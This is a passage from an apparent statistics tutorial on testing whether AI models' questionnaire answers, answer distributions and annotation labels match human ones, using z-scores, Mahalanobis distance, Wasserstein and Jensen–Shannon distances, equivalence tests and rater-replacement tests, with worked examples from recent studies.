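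Suppose people's usual levels of caution have a standard deviation of 8, and one person's answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 6. An AI's average over hundreds of runs represents its usual level, so the fair comparison is with people's usual levels. If that average is 18 points above the human mean, the AI is 18/8 = 2.25 standard deviations out and fails a test that requires it to be within the middle 95%. It would pass if it were compared with single answers from different people, because variances add and those answers have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, which puts the AI 1.8 standard deviations out. On a bell curve, 3.6% of values are more than 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.2% are more than 2.25 above it.

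For an average of m runs, the matching human standard deviation is

√(between² + within²/m)

With ten runs it is 8.2, close to 8. To use the formula, an evaluator has to know how much each person's own answers vary, which means asking some people twice. The standard deviation of the differences between first and second answers is √2 times the within-person standard deviation, so a value of 8.5 would imply the 6 in the example.

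The simplest alternative is to compare one randomly chosen AI run with people's single answers. The verdict may depend on which run is chosen, so the evaluator should report how many runs would pass. ChatGPT-3's openness percentile in Mei and colleagues' study came from 30 ratings of each statement, whereas each person rated each statement once.

Repeated runs can also mislead if the evaluator counts each run as a separate participant. The model in Brousse and Radpour's study would still have been one participant after a thousand more runs.

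### Ordinary on every trait, unlike anyone

An AI can pass a separate test on every trait and still have a combination of traits that hardly any person has. Suppose two traits have a correlation of 0.6 in a large sample, so that someone who is high on one is usually fairly high on the other. An AI that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both is unremarkable, since about a quarter of people are at least as far from the centre once the correlation is taken into account. If the AI is 1.5 above on the first and 1.5 below on the second, only one person in 280 is at least that far from the centre, although the AI would still pass the test on each trait.

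The *squared Mahalanobis distance* captures this difference. For two traits with correlation r, it is

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the AI's distances from the human means in standard deviations. The first AI's D² is 2.8 and the second's is 11.25. When traits are independent, the formula reduces to adding up the squares of the distances, however many traits there are.

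A random person has a 60% chance of being inside the middle 95% on all of ten independent traits, but only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) with 20 traits. Most people would therefore fail a rule that requires passing all 20 tests, while some very unusual AIs would pass. For example, an AI that is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on every trait would pass every test, but its D² would be 20 × 1.5² = 45, and only about one person in a thousand would have a higher D².

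If 20 traits are independent, an AI that is exactly average on all of them has a D² of 0. People's average D² is 20, and fewer than one person in 3,000 would have a D² below 5. Scores near the average are the most common on each trait, but almost nobody is near average on all 20, because nearly everyone is unusual on a few. The middle 95% of people have a D² between about 9.6 and 34.2, so an evaluator should look for distances that are too small as well as too large.

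The US Air Force found the same thing when it measured its flying personnel in 1950. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) took ten body measurements useful in clothing design and looked for men who were about average on all of them. "About average" meant within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which usually included a quarter to a third of the men. Of 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 had an average sleeve length. The next six measurements reduced the group to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and then 2 men, and neither of the last two was average on the tenth.

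Body measurements are correlated, which slowed the elimination. If the first five had been independent, only about six men would have remained after them instead of 28. Daniels also checked 100 other measurements of one of the last two men and found that only 62 were within the middle 40% of the group. The study shows that being ordinary in every respect is rare, but it doesn't show that a middle-95% range would exclude most people, because Daniels used a much narrower band.

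Averaging a model's runs can produce an all-average AI by accident. If a model reproduced a whole population perfectly, with a different character on each run, its average would be near the human mean on every trait. The evaluator would then be testing a person who did not appear in any run.

The distance is harder to calculate from a small sample, because twenty traits have 190 correlations and 30 people are too few to estimate them well. Rittmo and McIntosh report that the p-value from the standard test, Hotelling's T², is a substantially biased estimate of how unusual a case is, and their software includes a less biased alternative. An evaluator with a small sample should choose a few traits in advance rather than test twenty.

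### Why a pass may mean little

All these tests start from the assumption that the AI is one more person and check for evidence against that assumption. If there is none, the AI may behave like an ordinary person, or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

A small human sample is one reason these tests miss real differences. McIntosh points out in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology* that researchers have paid far more attention to the tests' false alarms than to missed cases. Suppose an AI's answers average two standard deviations above the human mean and vary as much as people's do. If the evaluator compares one of its answers with those of 20 people, Crawford and Howell's test flags the AI only about 46% of the time.

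Recruiting more people helps little, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the human distribution but doesn't make it narrower. Even with an unlimited human sample, the test would catch this AI only 52% of the time. Running the AI repeatedly gives a better estimate of the centre of its answers, provided that the evaluator uses the stricter human standard deviation described above.

Wide disagreement among people can make a test impossible to fail. If people's scores on a scale from 0 to 100 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, the calculated middle 95% runs from −9 to 109. That range covers the whole scale, so any answer the AI gives will pass.

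An evaluator can catch this problem in advance by writing down a few worrying answers and checking whether the test would flag them. If it would not, the evaluator should change the question or use an equivalence test, which the AI passes only if there is enough evidence that its answers are close to human ones.

### Judging a recent study

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) made several of these choices well in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, one of the largest recent comparisons of this kind. They gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the Big Five personality traits, they compared the models with 603,322 people who had taken the same 50-item test online. They calculated how many standard deviations each model's score was from the human mean, and the range containing the middle 95% of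 people's scores.

With so many people, sampling error is negligible, so Crawford and Howell's correction and the tolerance interval would make almost no difference. Shao and colleagues also rightly use the spread of individual people as the standard for comparison, rather than the uncertainty in their average. Treating each model as a single case is reasonable because repeated runs of one model were much more alike than runs of different models. A classifier given the answers and refusals from one run could identify the model, out of nine, about 84% of the time.

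The models and people were most alike on extraversion. On the other four traits, the models generally scored higher than people, with the largest gaps in conscientiousness and emotional stability.

The averaging error affects these gaps because each model's score is an average of ten runs, while each person took the test once. Personality scores are fairly stable, so the effect is probably modest. For example, if within-person variation made up 15% of the human variance, a model at 1.8 standard deviations would move to 1.95, which could matter only for models near the edge of the range. Half of the runs were in English and half in Chinese, and models tended to score lower on agreeableness and emotional stability in Chinese, so the average may not describe how a model behaves in either language.

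Missing answers are a bigger concern. Models could reply that a statement did not apply to an AI, and the researchers asked up to five times before recording no answer. Even so, answers were missing for 27% of the statements on emotional stability and 22% of those on conscientiousness, the traits with the largest gaps. Shao and colleagues scored each model on the statements it answered, but included only people who answered all 50. If models skipped statements on which they would have scored low, part of the gap comes from the scoring.

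Shao and colleagues also consider the five traits one at a time. If the traits were independent, about 77% of people would be inside the middle 95% on all five, so a model outside the range on one trait is not necessarily more unusual than many of the volunteers. The human data are public and large enough to estimate every correlation precisely. A fairer analysis would take one run in one language, rescore the people on the statements the model answered in that run, and count how many of the 603,322 were further from the centre than the model.

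## Testing whether an AI reproduces the whole spread of answers

An AI can give answers that pass as one person's and still poorly represent how a thousand people would answer. If it is used to simulate survey respondents or describe the opinions of a divided public, its answers need to match the distribution of human answers.

A single assistant doesn't need to reproduce the whole spread of human answers. If one person in ten is rude to strangers, people still wouldn't want an assistant that is rude in one conversation out of ten.

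Interest in simulated respondents comes largely from the cost of polling people. Fewer people now answer surveys, which makes polling much more expensive, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026).

### From repeated runs to digital twins

Running one model 1,000 times under one prompt produces 1,000 draws from the model's probabilities for the possible answers, not 1,000 respondents. With open models, researchers can read these probabilities directly. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) did this in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, but they were not sure that the probabilities should match the shares of people who give each answer. A 30% probability on "yes" may reflect uncertainty about the right answer rather than a prediction that 30% of people will say yes.

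Researchers give the model *personas* to widen the spread of its answers. These are short descriptions of different people, which might cover age, job, income and politics. A *digital twin* is a more detailed persona built from one real person's earlier answers. Researchers can then compare each twin with the person it is based on, as well as comparing the whole group of twins with the whole group of people.

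A third method asks the model, in a single prompt, how a whole group would divide. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) calls the group description a "mega-persona". The model forecasts the distribution of answers rather than playing the group's members one at a time, and the two methods can give very different results.

### Four measures of distance

Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Thirty choose 1, fifteen choose 2, ten choose 3, fifteen choose 4 and thirty choose 5. The table compares their answers with those of four invented AIs. One AI replaces some of the 1s with 2s, another replaces some of the 1s with 4s, a third gives milder answers on both sides, and the fourth always answers 3.

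| | Share giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (%) | Mean | Total variation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30, 15, 10, 15, 30 | 3.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Milder opponents | 10, 35, 10, 15, 30 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Converted opponents | 10, 15, 10, 35, 30 | 3.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Both camps milder | 20, 25, 10, 25, 20 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
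| Always neutral | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.87 |

*Total variation* is the share of the AI's answers that would have to change to produce the human distribution:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i and qᵢ is the AI's share. The first three AIs each have 20% of their answers in the wrong place, so they all score 0.20.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* distance is the largest gap, at any rating, between two groups' cumulative shares, meaning the share of answers at or below that rating. The cumulative shares are 30%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 100% for people, and 10%, 25%, 35%, 70% and 100% for the AI with converted opponents, so the distance is 20 points.

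The Wasserstein distance adds up all the gaps instead of taking the largest. For the same AI, the distance is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60, because a fifth of the answers have moved three steps.

*Jensen–Shannon* distance compares each distribution with the midpoint between them:

JS = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, and papers report both. A divergence of 0.25 equals a distance of 0.5, so readers need to check which one they are looking at.

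Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance ignore the order of the answers. They give the same score whether a strong opponent becomes a mild opponent or a mild supporter. That makes them suitable for options without an order, such as the buttons on a web page, but a poor choice for rating scales. (Kuric and colleagues describe Jensen–Shannon distance as sensitive to changes in order, but relabelling the options would leave it unchanged.)

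The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance uses the order of the answers but is weak at detecting a narrow spread. When both camps become milder, it doesn't add together the errors at the two ends, so the distance is only 0.10. For ratings and amounts of money, Wasserstein distance is usually the best of the four.

Some studies also report a measure of spread on its own, such as *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally common. It also ignores the order of the answers. In the example, it is 0.95 for people and 0.97 for the AI that makes both camps milder, so the AI's answers look slightly more varied even though they are more moderate. The standard deviation correctly shows less spread, falling from 1.64 to 1.45.

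### The distance between two groups of people

Even a perfect copy of the population would not score zero, because two random samples from the same population differ by chance. These differences don't cancel out, since a distance can't be negative. An evaluator therefore needs to know the *noise floor*, the distance to expect between two groups of people drawn from the same population.

The simplest way to find the floor is to split the human sample in half at random, measure the distance between the halves, and average the result over many splits. With the 100 people in the example, the total variation between two halves of 50 is about 0.15. An AI that scores 0.20 against 50 people is only a little worse than another 50 people would be. With 1,000 people, the floor drops to about 0.05, so a score of 0.20 is four times the floor.

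The comparison is fair only if the sample sizes match. If each half contains 50 people, the evaluator should compare 50 answers from the AI with one of the halves. The floor also rises with the number of options, because each option's share adds its own random error.

Ross and colleagues did not use a floor. They list people's divergence from themselves as 0, but two halves of their human sample would not match exactly. Huang and colleagues came closer to using one by resampling the human answers to their economic games.

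### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Many researchers run a significance test and treat a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that the AI and people are alike, even though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows how much a small study can miss. When the human sample is very large, the test finds a significant difference at the 5% level only if the largest gap in cumulative share is more than about

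1.36 / √n

where n is the number of AI runs. With 30 runs the threshold is 0.25, so the test will usually miss any smaller gap. It would catch the AI with milder opponents only about one time in five, although that AI has moved a fifth of the public. It would catch the AI that makes both camps milder less than one time in 20, which is no better than a false alarm rate.

A researcher who wants the AI to pass can therefore stop the runs early. Large studies have the opposite problem. With 10,000 runs the threshold is 0.014, so an AI that is off by two percentage points will probably fail, even if the difference is too small to matter to pollsters.

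### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test makes the AI prove that it is close enough. The standard procedure is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST, and evaluators can also use it when an AI might replace one member of a human panel. It has four steps:

1. Choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, before collecting the data.
2. Test whether the data rule out the AI being *below* people by the margin or more.
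3. Test whether they rule out the AI being *above* people by the margin or more.
4. Pass the AI only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

In an invented example, people cooperate 45% of the time in a game, the AI cooperates in 50% of its runs, and the margin is 10 points. The human sample is so large that its error is negligible. The AI has to be between 35% and 55%, so the upper limit is the hard one, only 5 points away. The standard error of the AI's rate is 50/√n points, and the 5 points must be at least 1.645 standard errors:

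n ≥ (1.645 × 50 / 5)² ≈ 270

About 270 runs are therefore needed. The table shows what would happen with other numbers of runs if the AI still cooperated in exactly half.

| Runs | 90% interval for the AI | Significantly different from 45%? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.8% to 58.2% | no | no |
| 300 | 45.3% to 54.7% | no | yes |
| 400 | 45.9% to 54.1% | yes | yes |

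With 100 runs, the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence, and a researcher who reported only the ordinary test would wrongly call this a match. With 400 runs, it shows that the AI differs from people, but by little enough to count as equivalent.

With 270 runs, an AI whose true rate is 50% would still fail about half the time, because chance would push its observed rate above 50%. An 80% chance of passing takes about 620 runs.

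The verdict also depends on the margin, which can't be chosen by statistics alone. With a margin of 5 points, this AI could never reliably pass, and with a margin of 20 points it would pass after about 30 runs. A sensible margin depends on how the results will be used. If a charity would run a different campaign when support for a policy changed by 5 points, a simulation that might be 10 points out isn't accurate enough. An evaluator could also set the margin to the gap between two familiar groups of people, so that readers can picture how large an error is allowed.

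When a question has more than two answers, the evaluator can set a margin for the Wasserstein distance instead. One test is enough, because a distance can only be too large. The evaluator repeatedly resamples both sets of answers, recalculates the distance each time, and passes the AI if at least 95% of the distances are below the margin. Sampling noise makes these distances larger, so a small study will tend to fail the AI.

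### Prompt wording as a source of error

All these calculations treat the AI's runs as independent, but every run under one prompt shares that prompt's wording. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, showed that ignoring this can be badly misleading. They had models play shoppers, who read messages such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and said whether they would be interested in the product. To account for the effect of wording, Helm and Priebe wrote many paraphrases of each message.

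They then split 50 paraphrases about sneakers into two sets with no real difference between them, and tested whether the personas preferred one set. A valid test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. Two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, did so more than 80% of the time in some designs. Adding personas, paraphrases or repeated runs made the problem worse.

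The tests fail because they treat each persona's answer as independent. If a slightly formal phrase makes one persona less interested, it tends to do the same to the others, so a hundred personas can agree because they all read the same phrase.

Helm and Priebe solve this by treating the paraphrases, rather than the personas, as the sample. For each pair of paraphrases, one per message, they average the difference in interest over all personas. Then they randomly flip the signs of these averages many times, as if the two messages had swapped places. The p-value is the share of flips that give an overall difference at least as large as the observed one. With five pairs there are 2⁵ = 32 sets of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A study with five pairs therefore can't reach the 5% level, however many personas it uses.

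Their experiment compares two messages among AI personas, not an AI with people, but the same error affects both. Suppose, in the cooperation example, that the AI's rate varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error is then roughly

√(8²/w + 50²/n)

where w is the number of wordings and n the total number of runs. With one wording and 300 runs it is 8.5 points instead of 2.9, and further runs can never bring it below 8. With 30 wordings and 600 runs in total it is 2.5, which is small enough for the AI to pass. Helm and Priebe likewise found that 20 paraphrases with five runs each detected real preferences better than five paraphrases with 20 runs each, for nearly every model.

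People are sensitive to wording too, and survey researchers have long given different versions of a question to random parts of a sample. An evaluator can do the same, using one set of versions for both people and the AI. Separately, the choice of model can change the results. Across the ten models that Helm and Priebe tested, the personas' preference between sneakers and boots varied in size and even direction, sometimes within one model family.

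### Matching clicks and phrases

Ross and colleagues' study from 2024 is an early attempt to score models against the full distribution of human answers. People rated 798 phrases by answering questions such as "Is a fake watch a watch?" on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a model's distribution as reasonably humanlike if its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution was within 0.25. Llama 3 70B, the best model overall, met this threshold for 75.3% of the phrases.

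Models did better on an easier test, which only required a single rating within one standard deviation of the human mean. The best scores were as high as 95%. But a simple rule that always answered "definitely yes" for adjectives like "useful" and "unsure" for adjectives like "fake" did nearly as well. This was because people disagreed so much about adjectives like "fake" that the middle rating was almost always close enough.

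On the stricter measure, Llama 3 70B had an average divergence of 0.26 for adjectives like "fake", worse than the 0.20 for a uniform spread over the five ratings. When asked about a "homemade cat", people spread their answers fairly evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", while the model put nearly all of its answers on "definitely yes", giving the maximum divergence of 1.00.

The researchers also tried to create variety by having the model write 12 short stories about each phrase and then rate the phrase in each story. The stories about homemade cats involved knitted and cardboard cats, and the divergence for that phrase fell to 0.33. Across all phrases, however, this method did worse, with 61.4% inside the cut-off.

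Kuric and colleagues gave newer models a more practical test. In a *first click test*, people see a picture of a web page or app and click where they would go to complete a task, such as activating a membership. The researchers took 12 of these tests from real companies, with 45 tasks and 3,431 participants in total, and gave GPT-4.1 the same pictures and a list of the places it could click.

With a mega-persona, the model's favourite place was also people's favourite in 71% of tasks. The rest of the distribution matched much less well. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model and people was 0.48, while two random halves of the people in a typical test would be about 0.14 apart, by a rough calculation. Normalised entropy averaged 0.43 for the model and 0.61 for people, and people clicked on nine different places per task and the model on five. The model usually gave one place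 the great majority of clicks and scattered the rest over places that few or no people had chosen, and it missed the wrong turns that designers run such tests to find.

The two distributions differed significantly in 53% of tasks. The other 47% were not necessarily matches, since the researchers did not test for equivalence.

The results were worse when the model played the participants one at a time. Nearly all the personas clicked on the same place, even though each had its own age, education and personality, and entropy fell to 0.02. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 had no significant effect on the mega-persona's clicks. Using GPT-5.2 with reasoning raised the entropy to 0.54 but did not bring the distribution significantly closer to people's.

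Answers to the follow-up questions show why spread alone is a poor target. Their entropy was about the same for the model (0.76) and people (0.72), but the distributions differed significantly on 45% of the questions. The model's answers followed the same mildly positive pattern on nearly every rating question, while people agreed almost completely on some questions and split into distinct groups on others.

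The researchers work for UXtweak, which sells tools for research with real users, so they have a commercial interest in finding that simulations fail. They also ran each condition only once, after trial runs had shown little variation. But the tasks came from ordinary company research, and other groups have also found a narrow spread.

Kuric and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models and people used different strategies in the 11–20 game. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best request depends on how many steps ahead the other player thinks. Researchers therefore need the full distribution of requests to see the mix of reasoning in the population, because the average reveals little about it.

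### Digital twins

Digital twins don't yet replicate the views of their originals, Gupta (2026) reports for Science News in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. Twins use more detail about each person than short personas do, which ought to help if short personas are too alike. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough evidence in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. Then 1,784 of these people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

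The researchers divided the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1 to get accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated how well the twins' answers correlated with people's, which shows whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

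| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% scored by a model that knows nothing about the person, and even random answers score 63%. Adding hundreds of the person's answers to the 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. The researchers explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both say 3, and the full twins might say 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

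The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it was modelled on, so the model's default opinions were outweighing the personal details. The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a human standard deviation. Asking eight to ten random people would estimate the average about as well as the whole set of twins did.

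Some of the errors were systematic. Twins trusted other people more than the people they simulated did, were more comfortable with hiring by algorithm, and were better informed about facts such as hidden fees. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall. The researchers built all the twins from one public dataset, using prompts for all but a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on the data. Another way of building twins might work better.

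Synthetic surveys of public opinion show the same weakness. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that Pew Research Center's synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and made particular errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

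Too much difference between groups and too little within them can cancel out in the pooled standard deviation. In the earlier example of two equal groups with means of 30 and 60, each group's standard deviation was 10 and the pool's was 18. Suppose every simulated member of the first group scores 27 and every simulated member of the second scores 63. The pool still has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 18, but everyone within a group now has the same score. A researcher who uses personas should therefore compare the simulated and human distributions within each group as well as in the pool.

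### Placing people among the models

Researchers can also reverse the comparison and ask where people fall in a distribution of models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* to find out which human habits of thought a system could learn from text alone.

Trott and colleagues used short stories in which one character puts an object in one place, such as a box, and another character moves it to a second place, such as a basket. The first character either sees the move or misses it. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence about where the first character thinks the object is or looks for it. In an earlier experiment, 613 people had each completed one story. Trott and colleagues gave all 192 versions to 41 open models and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations.

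People responded more strongly than any of the 41 models to whether the character had seen the move. They were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best models. The verb had a subtler effect. Both people and models were more likely to give the object's old location after "thinks" than after "looks for", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. This effect was larger in people than in about 49% of the models.

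Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could in principle explain the effect of the verb, but not people's full sensitivity to what a character knows. Testing 41 models is better than testing one, which might be unusual, but the models are not independent. By the rank formula used earlier for people, a result beyond all 41 would have a p-value of 1/42, or about 0.02. The evidence is weaker than that p-value implies because the models came from only five families and often differed only in size or final training. The verb's effect also varied so widely between models, even reversing in some, that a human result was almost certain to fall within their range. The sample left out the leading commercial models, and its larger models did better, so the gap in sensitivity may not hold for the strongest systems.

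## Testing whether an AI can replace one member of a human panel

When several people label the same items, such as comments that may be abusive, an AI that replaces one of them has to agree with the others item by item, not just overall. There is usually no answer key to check it against, because only people's judgement defines "abusive".

The simplest approach is to treat the majority label as correct and report how often the AI matches it. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the human raters match the majority themselves. An AI that matches it on 80% of comments is a poor substitute for raters who match it on 90%, but a good one for raters who match it on 70%. The comparison also favours the human raters, because each person's vote helps decide the majority and the AI's doesn't. Since 2025, researchers have proposed three replacement tests that compare the AI with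 the people it would replace.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, check whether an AI agrees with the rest of the panel about as well as each member does. Their test needs at least three raters, who should all label the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the AI, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out person.
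2. Calculate ρ(AI), the share of items on which the AI agrees with the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ(person), the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract to get the person's lead, d = ρ(person) − ρ(AI), and test whether it is smaller than an allowance, ε:

   t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

   where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. If t is far enough below zero, the AI beats this rater.
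4. Repeat for every rater. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance from the other raters' scores instead of exact matches.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the person agrees better with the others on 20 of 100 items, the AI does on 15, and they tie on 65. The ties cancel out, so d is 0.05, and s is about 0.6. With an allowance of 0.2, t = (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.06 = −2.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.007, and the AI beats this rater. With an allowance of 0.1, t is only −0.83 and the AI doesn't, although nobody's labels have changed. (Several raters give the AI several chances to win by luck, so the test also applies a correction. With three raters, a lone win needs a p-value below about 0.009, which 0.007 still satisfies.)

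The allowance reflects that an AI is cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the AI could replace an expert but not a crowd worker who had given the same labels. This makes sense when deciding what to buy, because experts cost more, but it means that a pass depends on the cost of the person being replaced as well as the quality of the AI's labels.

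The choice of allowance can determine whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, nearly all of them passed on every dataset once it exceeded 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They say that researchers may use any value they can reasonably justify, so a reader should check that the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

Using their recommended allowances, they tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. All six could replace the crowd workers who had inferred star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none could replace the experts who had compared chatbots' answers. Results also varied within the dataset of skin lesion photographs, where the models passed when counting colours but struggled to judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border.

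Other researchers now use the test to justify having an AI grade their experiments. For *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students labelled 146 questions to check an AI judge. Because the test counts how many raters the AI beats, a single comparison can decide the result when there are only three.

This is a *non-inferiority test*: the AI passes if the data rule out that it is worse than people by more than the allowance. Passing doesn't show that the AI is better than people or that it behaves like them. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) used the test to check an LLM's labels for patterns inside a language model, and concluded from a perfect result that the LLM was "statistically indistinguishable" from the human raters. The test can't support that conclusion, because an AI that agreed with the panel far better than any person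 did would also get a perfect result. The description does fit on that task, but only because the LLM's labels matched every rater's exactly.

### Swapping the AI into the panel

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Statistical Turing Test" to check whether an AI is indistinguishable from a human panel member. The test replaces one person with the AI and checks whether the panel agrees as much as before.

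To measure agreement, they use *Krippendorff's α*:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often pairs of raters disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree if they assigned the same labels at random. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. On ordered scales, larger differences count as more disagreement.

Because α corrects for chance, the same rate of disagreement can give very different values of α. Suppose pairs of raters disagree on 16% of comments. If half of all their labels are "abusive", random labels in the same proportion would disagree 50% of the time, and α is 1 − 0.16/0.50 = 0.68. If a tenth are "abusive", random labels would disagree 18% of the time, and α is 0.11. The raters agree on 84% of comments in both cases, but in the second case random labels would agree on 82%.

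The test has four steps:

1. Calculate α for the human panel.
2. Replace each person in turn with the AI, on the items that person labelled, and recalculate α.
3. Repeat both calculations on many random samples of the items, and average the results.
4. Use two one-sided tests, the equivalence procedure described earlier, to check that the average with the AI is neither lower nor higher than the human average by more than a margin. The margin is a fraction, such as half, of the difference in α between two separate groups of people.

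He and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o mini on 100 films, which people had rated from 1 to 5, and on political statements about COVID-19, which crowd workers had rated for truthfulness on a three-point scale. As a control, they replaced people with random labels. The table gives the larger of the two p-values because both must be below 0.05.

| | Films | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| α for people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
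| α with the AI | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p for the AI | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

A small p-value means the AI passes, because the test starts from the assumption that the AI changes α by more than the margin, and a small p-value is evidence against that. The AI therefore passed the test on films and failed it on fact-checking.

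He and colleagues conclude that fact-checking is harder to imitate because it depends on knowledge and political judgement, and they note that the AI kept to the middle of the scale. They may be right, but the test is poor evidence for it. Adding the AI changed α by only 0.002, well inside the average margin, and random labels came closer to passing than the AI did. The problem was the margin, which varied between repeats of the test by almost as much as its average size. If two groups of people happen to agree among themselves equally well, the margin is close to zero and no AI can pass.

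The effect of replacing one person also shrinks in proportion to the panel's size, as He and colleagues show. The film panel had 19 people, but the fact-checking panel had 43, so each swap there changed only about 2% of the labels, and even random labels barely lowered α.

The film result is also less certain than a p-value of 0.004 implies. The formula treats every resample as a separate observation, so drawing more resamples from the same labels can lower p, even though redrawing the same 100 films adds no information about the AI. On the film ratings, p tended to fall as the number of resamples grew, which He and colleagues took as a sign of stability.

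### Panels without regular members

Both tests need the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impossible. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts. Ten pairs were far too few to compare the AI reliably with any one person, so the paper reported only an average and left out the share of raters the AI beat.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a way round this in November 2026. The AltRA-Test ignores who gave each label:

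1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the AI's label.
3. Calculate α for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Calculate the margin, which is a tenth of the human disagreement:

   ε = 0.1 × (1 − α(people))

5. Repeat several hundred times. The AI passes if α(mixed) − α(people) + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

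When a panel has k labels and k is greater than three, the test multiplies the margin by 3/k, because one replacement then matters less.

If people's α is 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels must stay above 0.56. If people's α is 0.2, the margin doubles to 0.08, and the mixed panels may fall almost to 0.12, losing nearly two fifths of the agreement. The test is therefore more lenient where people agree less. Omar and colleagues intend this so that one rule can cover both factual and subjective tasks.

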